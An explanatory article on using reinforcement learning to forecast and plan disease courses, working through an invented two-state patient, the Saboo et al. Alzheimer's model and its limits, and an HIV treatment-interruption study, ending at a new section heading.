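# Reinforcement learning for predicting and planning the course of disease, and the modelling assumptions that limit its clinical use

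## What does it mean to plan the course of a disease with reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of choices that earns the highest total score over time. Much of medicine also involves sequences of choices. A doctor treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, decides on fluids, drugs that raise blood pressure and mechanical ventilation, watches the response, and decides again. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with one-time prediction, because each decision changes both the patient's future health and the treatments that remain available. The number of possible courses of treatment doubles with each yes-or-no decision, so ten decisions in a row allow 1,024.

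Planning the course of a disease with reinforcement learning requires a disease-progression model, which describes how a patient's condition changes over time with or without treatment, and a rule for choosing treatments that does well in that model. In *Modeling Medical Treatment Using Markov Decision Processes*, Schaefer, Bailey and colleagues give the example of a liver transplant from a living donor. The planner must decide each day whether to operate or wait, which requires one model of how the patient's health changes while waiting and another of how long the patient survives after the operation.

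RL agents normally learn by trial and error, which is unacceptable with real patients. In medicine they therefore learn from simulated patients or records of past care, and any errors in the simulator or the records can affect their recommendations.

### One patient, two choices

The standard definitions come from the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). One invented patient is enough to explain them. The patient has a slowly progressing illness, is stable today, and sees a doctor once a year. At each visit, the doctor decides whether to prescribe a drug.

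The *state* is the information about the patient that the agent has when it makes a decision. Here there are only two states, stable and progressed, but real studies use far more detail. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) describes a sepsis study by Weng and colleagues that started from 128 variables, including vital signs, laboratory values and other illnesses.

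An *action* is whatever the agent can choose, here giving the drug or not giving it. Actions can also be decisions other than prescriptions, as in another study from the same review, where the agent decided every ten minutes whether to keep a patient on a ventilator.

The *reward* is the number the agent tries to maximise. For the invented patient, it is 1 for each year that begins in the stable state. Side effects subtract 0.08 a year, so such a year on the drug gives 0.92. Health economists use a similar measure, the quality-adjusted life year, which multiplies time lived by a weight for its quality. Weng and colleagues instead used a reward of plus 100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and minus 100 if not.

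The *transition probability* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$ after action $a$. A clinician would call it a prognosis. Here, the patient has a 0.2 chance of progressing each year without the drug and a 0.1 chance with it. We assume that rewards end permanently at progression, so the progressed state is worth zero. This is a harsh simplification, since people go on living after an illness progresses, but it keeps the calculations short.

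A *policy* is a rule that assigns each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. For example, "Prescribe the drug while the patient is stable" is a policy. Liu and colleagues compare policies to clinical protocols, except that a policy can depend on many more details of the individual patient.

### Value and the Bellman equation

The agent maximises the *return*, a sum of all future rewards in which later rewards count for less. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, sets how much less. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a stable year that begins ten years from now counts about 60% as much as one that begins today ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). The *value* of a state under a policy is the return the agent can expect if it starts in that state and follows the policy.

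Value looks hard to compute because the future has no fixed end. The *Bellman equation* gets round this by writing the value of a state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it:

$$v(s) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $a$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the reward for it. For the untreated patient, the value of being stable is this year's reward of 1, plus 0.95 times the 0.8 chance of still being stable next year and facing the same prospects again. The progressed state adds nothing. So

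$$v = 1 + 0.95 \times 0.8 \times v, \qquad v = \frac{1}{1 - 0.76} = \frac{1}{0.24} = 4.17$$

With the drug, the reward is 0.92 and the chance of staying stable is 0.9:

$$v = \frac{0.92}{1 - 0.855} = \frac{0.92}{0.145} = 6.34$$

The drug wins comfortably. Without discounting, the untreated patient could expect five stable years and the treated one ten, worth 9.2 after side effects.

To find the best policy, the agent chooses the action with the largest right-hand side in every state. Schaefer and colleagues describe how to do this by working backwards. If only one year counts, the drug is worth 0.92 and going without it is worth 1, so going without is better. If two years count, going without is worth 1 + 0.76 = 1.76 and the drug is worth 0.92 + 0.855 = 1.775, so the drug is slightly better. As the horizon lengthens, the gap widens and the value rises towards 6.34.

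The discount factor matters for the same reason. An agent with a factor of zero considers only the coming year, so it would never prescribe this drug, whose whole benefit comes later. In the example, the drug becomes worthwhile once the factor passes about 0.49. Choosing the factor requires a judgement about how people value future health, which does not follow a simple pattern. Schaefer and colleagues cite research in which people discounted health more steeply than money. They also cite a study in which many women wanted to avoid anaesthesia a month before giving birth but changed their minds during labour, a reversal that a single constant factor cannot reproduce.

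An RL agent is useful when there are too many states to solve the problem exactly, or when nobody has specified the transition probabilities. It can simulate many patients, average the returns that follow each choice in each state, and shift towards the choices with higher averages. When there are too many states and choices to store an average for each combination, a neural network can estimate the values instead. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes *model-based* RL, which represents the transitions explicitly, from *model-free* RL, which learns a policy without doing so.

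### One wrong probability

Now suppose the drug doesn't lower the risk. The true yearly risk on treatment is then 0.2, the same as without it, and the model's 0.1 is wrong. The patient still has the side effects, so the value of treatment is 0.92/0.24 = 3.83, below the 4.17 for no treatment. The right advice therefore changes from treating to not treating.

| Choice | Yearly risk of progression | Reward per stable year | Value |
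|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 0.20 | 1.00 | 4.17 |
| Drug, as modelled | 0.10 | 0.92 | 6.34 |
| Drug, weaker effect | 0.15 | 0.92 | 4.78 |
| Drug, near break-even | 0.18 | 0.92 | 4.16 |
| Drug, no effect | 0.20 | 0.92 | 3.83 |

The break-even risk is about 0.18, so the drug has to prevent roughly a tenth of progressions to be worth its side effects. Whether it is worth using depends on which side of 0.18 the true risk falls. Better computation can't determine this, because the Bellman equation gives an exact answer for whatever probability is put into it. Training an agent on a million more simulated patients would only bring its estimate closer to 6.34.

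A useless drug could appear to halve the risk because of confounding, for instance if doctors mostly gave it to patients who would have stayed stable anyway. It could also appear to do so by chance when the numbers are small. Suppose the estimate rests on two progressions in 20 patient-years of treatment. If the drug has no effect, two or fewer progressions would still occur about one time in five.

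The invented patient needs only two transition probabilities. Schaefer and colleagues call data perhaps the biggest obstacle to wider use of these models, because every combination of patient state and treatment needs enough observations, which typically requires good data on thousands of patients. For example, the model in *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024) sorts intensive-care patients into 750 states, plus survival and death, and splits the doses of intravenous fluid and of blood-pressure drugs into five levels each. That makes 25 possible actions and 18,750 pairs of state and action, each with its own transition probabilities.

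### What the agent cannot see

States, actions, transitions and rewards together form a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Its central assumption, the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on anything earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on how the state is defined rather than on how the world behaves. If patients who have been stable for five years progress less often than newly diagnosed patients, the state "stable" omits relevant information, and the modeller can add the years since diagnosis. Each such addition multiplies the number of states, and so the number of probabilities to estimate.

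An ordinary MDP also assumes that the agent knows which state the patient is in, but doctors often don't know this. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes test results as partial measurements of the patient's state. In a *partially observed MDP*, the agent receives an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state, and has to work out how likely each state is.

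The invented patient now takes a yearly memory test that correctly flags 90 percent of people who have progressed and wrongly flags 10 percent of those who have not. After a year without the drug, the probability of progression before the test is 20 percent. A positive result raises it to 0.18/0.26, or 69 percent, and a negative result lowers it to about 3 percent. The agent can then use this probability as its state and plan as before. But the probability can take any value between 0 and 100 percent, so even with two hidden states the agent must plan over a continuous range. Schaefer and colleagues note that exact solutions are infeasible with even a moderate number of hidden states, which is why practical systems use approximations.

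### Four uses, and where the probabilities come from

Researchers apply this framework to disease in four ways, which differ mainly in where the transition probabilities come from. One of the four involves no choice of treatment.

*Reinforcement Learning based Disease Progression Model for Alzheimer's Disease* (Saboo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2021) uses reinforcement learning for prediction. Its equations describe how amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the disease, spreads through the brain and how brain regions shrink. They don't describe how the regions share mental work, so an agent sets how much information each region processes at each step. The agent loses reward for unmet mental demand and for energy spent. Running the equations and the agent forward together forecasts one person's cognition over ten years. Brady and Yeh (2026) observe in *ALPACA* that a policy of this sort models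 how the brain responds to damage and is not a treatment plan. It covers only the "no drug" row of the table above.

Saboo and colleagues tested their model on 160 participants in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a North American study that follows volunteers for years with brain scans, biological markers and memory tests. ADNI has enrolled more than 2,400 people since 2004, from those with normal cognition to those with mild dementia (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core*, 2024). Participants typically return every six to twelve months, though some miss visits or drop out (*Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework*, 2026).

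A second use is to train a treatment policy in a *mechanistic simulator*, a set of equations for the biology with constants fitted to data. For RL, a simulator must accept an action and return a new state and a reward. *Towards Effective Patient Simulators* (Liventsev, Härmä and Petković, 2021) excludes from its survey a program that generates entire synthetic medical records, because the program can't show what a different treatment would have done. The survey includes the UVA/Padova equations for type 1 diabetes, which clinical experts wrote and checked against data from 32 people. The equations supplied the transitions, and other researchers added a reward based on an index of diabetes risk. An agent can then practise dosing insulin any number of times. The simulator's predictions follow from the equations, so they are wrong wherever the equations leave out something that matters.

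When no adequate equations exist, researchers can use machine learning to fit the transitions to patient records. The result is a *learned simulator*, or world model. Brady and Yeh built theirs, ALPACA, from ADNI visits. Every six simulated months, the agent picks any combination of 17 classes of medicine, and its reward depends on the change in a memory score. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) also pairs a patient model learned from past records with a treatment policy. In a learned simulator, the 0.1 is a pattern in data, so it is open to both of the errors that could make a useless drug look good. Liventsev and colleagues describe a learned sepsis simulator in which a few treatments guaranteed recovery because they had occurred only a handful of times, always before a good outcome.

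*Offline RL* learns a policy from a fixed set of records, without using a simulator or trying anything new. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, calls this the usual situation in healthcare. The most common data source is MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a public database of hospital records whose third version covers about 43,000 intensive-care patients from 2001 to 2012. The clinicians' treatment pattern in such records is called the *behaviour policy*, and the agent's task is to improve on it using only what those clinicians did. The new policy is hard to test because the records contain outcomes only under the old one. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) reviews 50 offline studies in healthcare published since 2016. Only three tested their models prospectively in people,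 two used a simulated environment, and 45 relied on historical data alone.

Offline RL and learned simulators can overlap. Weng and colleagues used MIMIC records to learn a policy that sets hourly blood-glucose targets for patients with sepsis. To evaluate it, they counted how often patients in the records had moved from one state to another and used those frequencies to generate new patient histories under the policy. They estimated from these histories that 90-day mortality would fall from 31 percent to 24.7 percent if doctors could keep patients within the recommended ranges. Like the 6.34 for the invented drug, this estimate is right if the counted frequencies match what would happen to patients treated that way.

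## How can an agent predict a disease when it has no treatment to choose?

An agent can forecast a disease if its actions represent something that happens inside the patient. In the Alzheimer's model by Saboo and colleagues, each action divides mental work between brain regions. No accepted equation describes how a shrinking brain does this, and the available data are too limited to learn one easily. Saboo and colleagues assumed that the brain divides the work to meet as much mental demand as it can for the energy it uses. If so, an agent that optimises the same trade-off in a simulated brain should divide the work as a real brain does, and its choices can replace the missing equation.

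### The equations around the agent

The model treats the brain as a graph, with regions as nodes and the nerve tracts between them as edges. For real people it uses only two regions. One is the hippocampus, which is important for memory and is the disease's main early target. The other is the prefrontal cortex, which supports planning and control. Amyloid spreads along the tracts:

$$\frac{dD}{dt} = -\beta H D$$

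Here $D$ lists how fast amyloid is building up in each region, $\beta$ sets the speed of spread, and $H$ is the graph Laplacian, a matrix that compares each region with its neighbours. For two regions joined by a tract of strength 1, the equation reduces to $dD_1/dt = -\beta(D_1 - D_2)$. Build-up slows in the region where it was faster and speeds up in the other, until the two rates match. The sum of the rates never changes, so total amyloid in this model grows at a constant rate.

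Each region $v$ then shrinks for two reasons:

$$\frac{dX_v}{dt} = -\alpha_1 D_v - \alpha_2 Y_v$$

$X_v$ is the region's size and $Y_v$ is its activity. The first term is damage from amyloid. The second is wear from the activity itself, which some researchers think speeds up degeneration. Activity depends on how much information the region processes, $I_v$:

$$Y_v = \gamma \frac{I_v}{X_v}$$

A smaller region therefore has to be more active to do the same work. Here $\gamma$ is a scaling constant, not the discount factor, and Saboo and colleagues set it to 1. Cognition, $C$, is the sum of $I_v$ over the regions, and the energy cost, $M$, is the sum of $Y_v$.

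The missing piece is $I_v$, a hypothetical quantity that no scanner measures. Each year, the agent receives the sizes of the regions and last year's values of $I_v$, and raises or lowers each value by up to 2. Its reward is

$$R = -\left[\lambda\,(C_{task} - C) + M\right]$$

$C_{task}$ is the mental demand, fixed at 10. This is the full score on the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of cognition, after Saboo and colleagues divided its scores by 3. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much energy the agent should spend to avoid one point of unmet demand.

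### One year in a two-region brain

If the regions have sizes 3.5 and 3.4 and each processes 5 units, their activities are 5/3.5 = 1.43 and 5/3.4 = 1.47, so the total energy use is 2.90. Cognition is 10, which meets the demand, so the reward is −2.90.

Suppose amyloid removes 0.05 from each region this year and $\alpha_2$ is 0.05 (both numbers are invented). The first region shrinks by 0.05 + 0.05 × 1.43 = 0.121 and the second by 0.124, which leaves sizes of 3.38 and 3.28. If the agent keeps the same division next year, the person's test score doesn't change, but the brain's energy use rises by almost 4%, to 3.01, and the extra activity wears the regions down a little faster.

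The agent could also save energy by doing less work. Dropping one unit of work from the first region saves 1/3.5 = 0.29 in energy but adds $\lambda$ to the penalty for unmet demand. The work is therefore worth doing when $\lambda = 1$, but when $\lambda = 0.25$ the best choice for that year is to do no work at all, which gives a cognition score of zero. In any single year, a region is worth using only if its size is greater than $1/\lambda$.

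Nobody has measured $\lambda$, so Saboo and colleagues tried 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2, and chose 1 because it gave the best forecasts for a validation group of volunteers. At 0.25, a region must be larger than 4 to be worth using, but the average sizes in their diagnostic groups ran from 3.6 to 3.9. The forecasts at that setting were wrong by 6.3 to 7.7 points on the ten-point scale, depending on how the work was split at the start. The error fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 at 0.5, and to around 0.5 at both 1 and 2.

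The data therefore rule out a brain that gives up thinking to save energy, but they barely distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 2. The case that the brain maximises this reward is also weaker, because the reward contains a number chosen to make the forecasts fit.

### The ten-year test

Of the 160 ADNI volunteers, 52 were cognitively normal at the start, 23 had significant concerns about their memory, and 85 had mild cognitive impairment. In each of five rounds, Saboo and colleagues used 64% of the volunteers to fit the model, 16% to tune it and 20% to test it. Each forecast started from a test volunteer's baseline measurements.

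They compared the forecasts with those of two methods that use no equations for the biology. Support vector regression fits a flexible curve that relates baseline measurements to later scores. MinimalRNN is a recurrent neural network, which processes a patient's history one visit at a time and carries a summary forward. They also ran their own equations without RL, searching each year separately for the division of work with the highest reward.

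| Method | Mean error, ADNI (ten-point scale) | Same error in MMSE points | Mean error, synthetic patients (ten-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations with RL | 0.537 | 1.6 | 0.641 |
| Equations without RL | 0.595 | 1.8 | 1.009 |
| MinimalRNN | 0.599 | 1.8 | 1.395 |
| Support vector regression | 0.495 | 1.5 | 0.658 |

The RL model's error was about 10% lower than MinimalRNN's, but the regression had a lower error than both. The differences are small. The largest on the ADNI data is about a third of an MMSE point, and the standard deviations of the errors range from 0.07 to 0.14 on the ten-point scale.

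The result without RL helps show that an error of 0.6 is little evidence of forecasting skill. Each unit of work uses $1/X$ in energy however much the region is already doing, so the plan that uses the least energy in a single year gives all the work to the larger region. In the example above, this would lower energy use from 2.90 to 2.86. As a result, the version without RL forecast a score of either 0 or 10 for each person. A forecast of 0 for someone who scores 9 is wrong by 9 points, so with an average error of 0.595, very few forecasts can have been wrong in this way. This version must have predicted full marks at nearly every visit. RL improved on that nearly trivial forecast by less than a fifth of an MMSE point.

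Saboo and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence for RL. However, their agent could change each region's work by at most 2 units a year, while the year-by-year search had no such limit. The improvement could therefore come from planning ahead, from preventing sudden jumps, or both.

The researchers respond to the regression's lower error by arguing that its forecasts looked unrealistic. The regression's average curve rose at year nine and then dropped steeply at year ten. They attribute this to a shortage of late data, since 60 people had data at year eight, 17 at year nine and four at year ten. Their criticism of the curve's shape is fair, because a group with a progressive disease shouldn't suddenly improve. But the shortage affects their own model too. Its curve is smooth because the equations change gradually, and four people can't show whether it is right. The researchers could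 score forecasts only at visits where a volunteer had taken the test, so the "ten-year" error mostly reflects earlier years.

The synthetic patients provide a cleaner comparison because the model's equations are correct for them by construction. Saboo and colleagues generated 200 of these patients from the equations, with a fixed rule for dividing the work. The RL model's error was still only slightly lower than the regression's (0.641 against 0.658), so even a correct account of the biology gave almost no advantage in accuracy.

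Average error also doesn't show whether the model correctly ranks groups by how fast they decline. The model forecast that cognitively normal volunteers would decline about as fast as people with mild impairment, and faster than people with memory concerns. Saboo and colleagues attribute this to the baseline scans. The normal group's average hippocampus size was 3.81, closer to the early-impairment group's 3.77 than to the 3.94 of people with memory concerns, and the normal group had the most amyloid in the hippocampus.

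The forecast starts from these scans, along with age, sex and genetic risk. It does not use the person's baseline test score, so two people who match on these inputs get the same forecast even if one already scores much lower. This is a serious weakness in a model that Saboo and colleagues hope will help identify people at risk of decline.

### Estimating the constants from sparse data

The constants $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\beta$ determine how fast a simulated brain deteriorates. To estimate them, researchers need repeated measurements of the same people. On average, each volunteer had data for only 31% of the eleven possible yearly visits, or between three and four visits.

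Estimates for individuals varied so much that Saboo and colleagues pooled people into four groups, defined by sex and by whether they carried APOE-e4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. Everyone in a group has the same constants, so their forecasts differ only because their baseline scans and ages differ.

The evidence for these groups is weak. Saboo and colleagues tested whether age, education, sex or APOE-e4 was associated with any of the three fitted constants in each of the five rounds. Four of these 60 tests gave a p-value below 0.05, and about three would be expected to by chance if none of the associations were real.

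The simulation also needs the current rate of amyloid build-up, but a baseline scan shows only how much has accumulated. Saboo and colleagues therefore assumed that build-up began at age 50 in everyone, and calculated the rate from that. They did not use functional MRI scans of brain activity, because very few volunteers had them together with the other data. Without those scans, the data determine only the product of $\alpha_2$ and $\gamma$, and cannot be used to test the equation that links activity to size.

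### Different equations with the same fit

Saboo and colleagues replaced $1/X$ with $1/X^2$ in that equation, estimated the constants again and retrained the agent. The mean error was 0.539, compared with 0.537 for the original equation.

The two equations describe different biology. If a region shrinks to half its size and keeps doing the same work, its activity doubles under the first equation and quadruples under the second. A treatment that preserved enough tissue to keep a region 10% larger would lower its activity by 9% under the first equation and 17% under the second, and lower activity means less wear in later years. The volunteers' test scores fit both equations equally well. Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that the available measurements can't determine which of several explanations is correct. Repeated measurements of brain activity might distinguish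 between the two equations.

Another possibility, which matters even more for treatment, is that activity harms the brain by increasing amyloid instead of damaging regions directly. Saboo and colleagues wrote equations for this version but could not fit them, because they needed at least four sets of measurements per person and more than 100 of the 160 volunteers had only three.

In the earlier example, the first region shrank by 0.121 in a year, with 0.05 caused by amyloid and 0.071 by activity. A drug that removed all amyloid would leave the 0.071 untouched in the original model, but it would stop the shrinkage completely in the alternative, where all shrinkage happens through amyloid. A researcher using the model to choose treatments would therefore reach very different conclusions from the two versions, and the existing data aren't enough to determine which version to trust.

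### Did compensation emerge?

Many researchers think a damaged brain compensates by shifting work to healthier regions. Saboo and colleagues found this pattern in their forecasts, although they had not programmed it explicitly. On average, the hippocampus processed less information over time and the prefrontal cortex processed more, which kept cognition steady for a while. Later, the prefrontal cortex also processed less, and cognition declined.

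To find out what caused the compensation, the agent was retrained with only part of the reward, and neither version compensated. With only unmet demand in the reward, the agent roughly kept the original division of work for all ten years. With only energy cost, it stopped all work, and cognition fell to zero by the third year.

These experiments make the pattern less surprising, because compensation follows from the reward and the equations together. In the full model, the hippocampus starts with 7 of the 10 units of work, so it is highly active, deteriorates faster and comes to need more energy for the same work. An agent that has to meet demand and is penalized for using energy will move work to the region that needs less of it.

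The choice of starting point also contributed to the apparent compensation by the prefrontal cortex. Saboo and colleagues selected the 7-to-3 split from five candidates, all of which gave the hippocampus at least 6 of the 10 units, so any move towards an equal split would have looked like compensation.

Prefrontal activity also rose early in the simulated disease, as it does in some imaging studies. But the model calculates activity as $I/X$, so activity must rise whenever a region takes on more work or shrinks while doing the same amount.

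Showing compensation in real brains takes more data. *Operationalizing compensation over time in neurodegenerative disease* proposes tracking brain volume, activity and performance together. If the brain is compensating, activity should rise as volume falls while performance holds steady, and later both activity and performance should decline. *Testing a longitudinal compensation model in premanifest Huntington's disease* warns that researchers have often identified compensation only after seeing the results, and that changes in activity may simply result from the damage. Saboo and colleagues' model offers a useful hypothesis, that efficient division of work could produce compensation, but they could not test it because they had data on volume and performance but not measured activity.

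### Do other learning algorithms agree?

If efficiency determines how the brain divides its work, any algorithm that finds the most efficient policy should produce similar forecasts. Saboo and colleagues used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how much the policy can change in each training update. They report that it earned more reward than proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular alternative.

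In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Prediction*, Ali, Farooq and colleagues (2023) built on an open-source version of the model. They trained the agent with five random seeds for each of five splits of the data. Repeating the training matters because RL agents can learn different policies from the same data when only the seed changes.

Ali, Milani and colleagues (2024) compared four RL algorithms on ten-year forecasts in a larger follow-up, *Unifying Interpretability and Explainability for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Prediction*, and found that only one modelled the disease satisfactorily. They name TRPO as the best method in the documentation for their code.

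One explanation is that the other algorithms failed to find a good policy, as PPO's lower reward in the original study suggests. That would be a practical training problem, and the efficiency assumption could still be correct. Alternatively, some of them may have earned just as much reward by dividing the work differently. Maximising the reward would then not determine a single course of disease, and the good forecasts would depend on a quirk of TRPO. Comparing each algorithm's reward with its forecasting error would help to distinguish these explanations.

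Ali and colleagues also applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. They concluded that all four algorithms failed to capture the importance of amyloid, one of the defining features of the disease. This may be partly because the agent in the original design receives only region sizes and the previous division of work, so amyloid can affect its choices only by shrinking the regions. An explanation of those choices may therefore omit amyloid, even though the surrounding equations depend on it, and so be a poor guide to why a particular patient is declining.

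### Forecasting without reinforcement learning

Few researchers have followed Saboo and colleagues in using RL to make the forecast. In 2026, Brady and Yeh discussed only two earlier RL environments for Alzheimer's, the one by Saboo and colleagues and one in which the agent chooses treatments. In Brady and Yeh's own ALPACA, a transformer (the type of neural network behind modern chatbots) makes the forecast and RL only chooses the medicines, so there is no need to assume that the brain maximises a reward.

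Most forecasting research does not make that assumption, and it has shown how hard cognitive scores are to predict. The TADPOLE challenge invited teams to forecast the progress of ADNI volunteers. According to *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge* (2020), only one individual method predicted scores on ADAS-Cog13, another cognitive test, better than informed random guessing. That method was a simple statistical model with age as its only predictor. The forecasts covered an average of 1.4 years, which is a reason to be cautious about claims of accuracy over ten years.

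More recent models have been tested on many more people. In *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) trained five models on data from 2,111 ADNI participants and tested them on 2,312 people in studies from the United States, Australia and Singapore. The best overall was a neural network that receives a summary of each person's history, including the latest, highest and lowest value of each measurement and its recent rate of change. It remained the best for forecasts up to six years ahead.

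The model from Saboo and colleagues outperformed MinimalRNN, among others, but they had trained MinimalRNN on about 100 people and given it only the baseline visit. They acknowledge that the small sample may explain its weaker result. Zhang and colleagues trained MinimalRNN on about 1,900 people at a time and gave it several past visits for each person who had them. The comparison by Saboo and colleagues is therefore weak evidence of which approach would perform better with more data. They also tested their model only on ADNI volunteers, so its accuracy elsewhere is unknown.

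*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced Delphi-2M, which extends this approach to more than 1,000 diseases. The model treats a person's medical history as a sequence of diagnoses, much as a language model treats text as a sequence of words, and predicts which diagnosis will come next and when. Repeating this step simulates the person's complete future medical history. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study.

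The Delphi-2M study measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a person who develops a disease than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Delphi-2M averaged about 0.76 across diseases, and 0.70 for diagnoses ten years ahead. For dementia, it performed about as well as the risk scores doctors already use. Without retraining, it averaged 0.67 on Danish records, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. These figures can't be compared directly with errors in MMSE points, because Delphi-2M predicts diagnoses, not cognitive scores.

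The model's simulated futures are much less certain for individuals than for populations. About 17% of its predicted diagnoses were correct in the first simulated year, and fewer than 14% were correct after 20 years. Predictions based only on age and sex were correct 12 to 13% of the time.

Shmatko and colleagues also found that the model had learned patterns in how the data were collected. UK Biobank lacked hospital records for some participants, and hospitals make 93% of the sepsis diagnoses in the data. Delphi-2M predicted sepsis at eight times the rate for people who had any other hospital record. Some of that difference may reflect real illness, but some comes from the missing records, so deleting someone's hospital records would lower their predicted risk of sepsis without changing their actual risk. Shmatko and colleagues therefore warn against using the model's associations to decide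 how to change a person's health.

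## How is a treatment policy trained in a simulator made of equations?

An agent can learn to choose treatments in a mechanistic simulator if the drug acts on something specific in the equations, such as the rate at which a virus infects cells. Researchers have trained agents this way for HIV, type 1 diabetes and cancer, and the procedure is much the same each time:

1. The researchers write equations for the disease and for the drug's effect on it.
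2. They choose values for the constants, such as how fast infected cells die. Each set of values describes one *virtual patient*, and varying the values produces a *virtual cohort*.
3. The agent sees a virtual patient's state and picks a dose. A computer solves the equations forward to the next visit, which gives a new state and a reward.
4. After many visits, the agent shifts its policy towards the doses that earned more, and the cycle repeats.

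*Dynamic Control of Stochastic Evolution* (2019) used RL against drug resistance in simulated tumours. It notes that an agent trained in a simulator, unlike one that learns from patient records, isn't limited to treatments that doctors have already tried. But if the simulator's equations are wrong about an untried treatment, training won't correct them.

### HIV: learning when to stop the drugs

HIV infects CD4 cells, which coordinate the immune response, and without treatment it usually destroys enough of them to cause AIDS. Drugs suppress the virus but don't cure the infection. In the early 2000s their side effects were often severe, so some researchers studied *structured treatment interruptions* (STIs), or planned breaks from the drugs. They hoped that brief returns of the virus would strengthen the immune response until it could control the infection without drugs. In *Clinical data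 based optimal STI strategies for HIV*, Ernst, Stan and colleagues (2006) used RL to look for the best schedule of breaks.

Their virtual patient came from Adams, Banks and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Multidrug Therapies for HIV*. It has six state variables: healthy and infected CD4 cells, healthy and infected macrophages (another type of immune cell), free virus, and the killer T cells that destroy infected cells. The equation for infected CD4 cells, $T_1^*$, is typical:

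$$\frac{dT_1^*}{dt} = (1-\varepsilon_1)\,k_1 V T_1 - \delta T_1^* - m_1 E T_1^*$$

New infections depend on the amounts of virus, $V$, and healthy cells, $T_1$. Infected cells die at rate $\delta$, and killer T cells, $E$, remove more of them. One drug blocks 70% of new infections in CD4 cells ($\varepsilon_1 = 0.7$). A second cuts the production of infectious virus by 30%. Every five days the agent chooses both drugs, one of them, or neither.

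In this model, an infected patient who takes no drugs can settle into either of two stable states. In the unhealthy state, the patient has 164 CD4 cells per cubic millimetre and almost no killer T cells. In the healthy state, the CD4 count is 968 and the immune system keeps the virus low. Adams and colleagues chose the model partly because it has both states, as they wanted to represent people such as the "Berlin Patient", who interrupted treatment twice and then controlled the virus without drugs. The possibility of lasting control without drugs was therefore an assumption built into the simulator before any agent used it.

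The agent learned by *fitted Q-iteration*. A Q-function gives the total reward to expect from taking action $u$ in state $x$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The algorithm starts with the immediate reward and looks one step further ahead in each round:

$$Q_N(x,u) = r(x,u) + \gamma \max_{u'} Q_{N-1}(x',u')$$

Here $x'$ is the state that followed in the data. In each round, a set of 50 decision trees learns to predict the right-hand side from the state and the action, so the agent can also estimate it for states absent from the data. Ernst and colleagues ran 400 rounds.

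Training began with 30 virtual patients, who received random treatments for 1,000 days. For the next 30 patients, the agent's latest policy chose 85% of the treatments and the rest were random. Ten such groups supplied 60,000 transitions. All 300 patients had the same constants and started in the same unhealthy state, so they differed only in the treatments they received.

The final policy switched the drugs on and off for about 380 days and then stopped them permanently, leaving the patient moving toward the healthy state. It led to more CD4 cells and less virus than either constant treatment or no treatment.

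### Why interruptions work in the model

The explanation lies in the equation for killer T cells. If $I$ is the total number of infected cells per millilitre, then

$$\frac{dE}{dt} = \lambda_E + \left(\frac{b_E I}{I+K_b} - \frac{d_E I}{I+K_d} - \delta_E\right)E$$

Infected cells stimulate the killer T cells (the $b_E$ term), but a heavy infection impairs them (the $d_E$ term). With the published constants, the bracket is positive only when $I$ is between 82 and 1,218. An untreated patient in the unhealthy state has about 12,000 infected cells, well above this range. If treatment pushes the number below 82, the killer T cells decline for lack of stimulation. Well-timed breaks in treatment can keep the number of infected cells within the range until there are enough killer T cells to control the infection.

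The reward also favours stopping the drugs. Ernst and colleagues minimised a cost taken from the earlier model. With the signs reversed, the reward for each five-day step is

$$r = 1000\,E - 0.1\,V - 20{,}000\,\varepsilon_1^2 - 2{,}000\,\varepsilon_2^2$$

Putting the two stable states into this formula shows how much each part matters:

| Part of the reward | Unhealthy state | Healthy state |
|---|---|---|
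| Killer T cells | +24,000 | +353,108,000 |
| Free virus | −6,392 | −42 |
| Both drugs, if given | −9,980 | −9,980 |

Almost all of the reward comes from killer T cells. Giving both drugs for five days lowers the reward as much as losing ten killer T cells per millilitre. The reward doesn't include CD4 cells, whose loss causes AIDS.

Suppose a patient in the healthy state took both drugs permanently. Solving the equations with the drugs on gives a steady state with about 300 copies of the virus per millilitre instead of 415, and slightly more CD4 cells. But because the drugs would help control the virus in place of some killer T cells, the number of these cells would fall from 353,000 to about 45,000, and the reward would drop by 87%. The patient would be a little better off by the usual clinical measures, but the agent would avoid the treatment because its reward counts killer T cells as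 a benefit in themselves.

### What happened when people interrupted treatment

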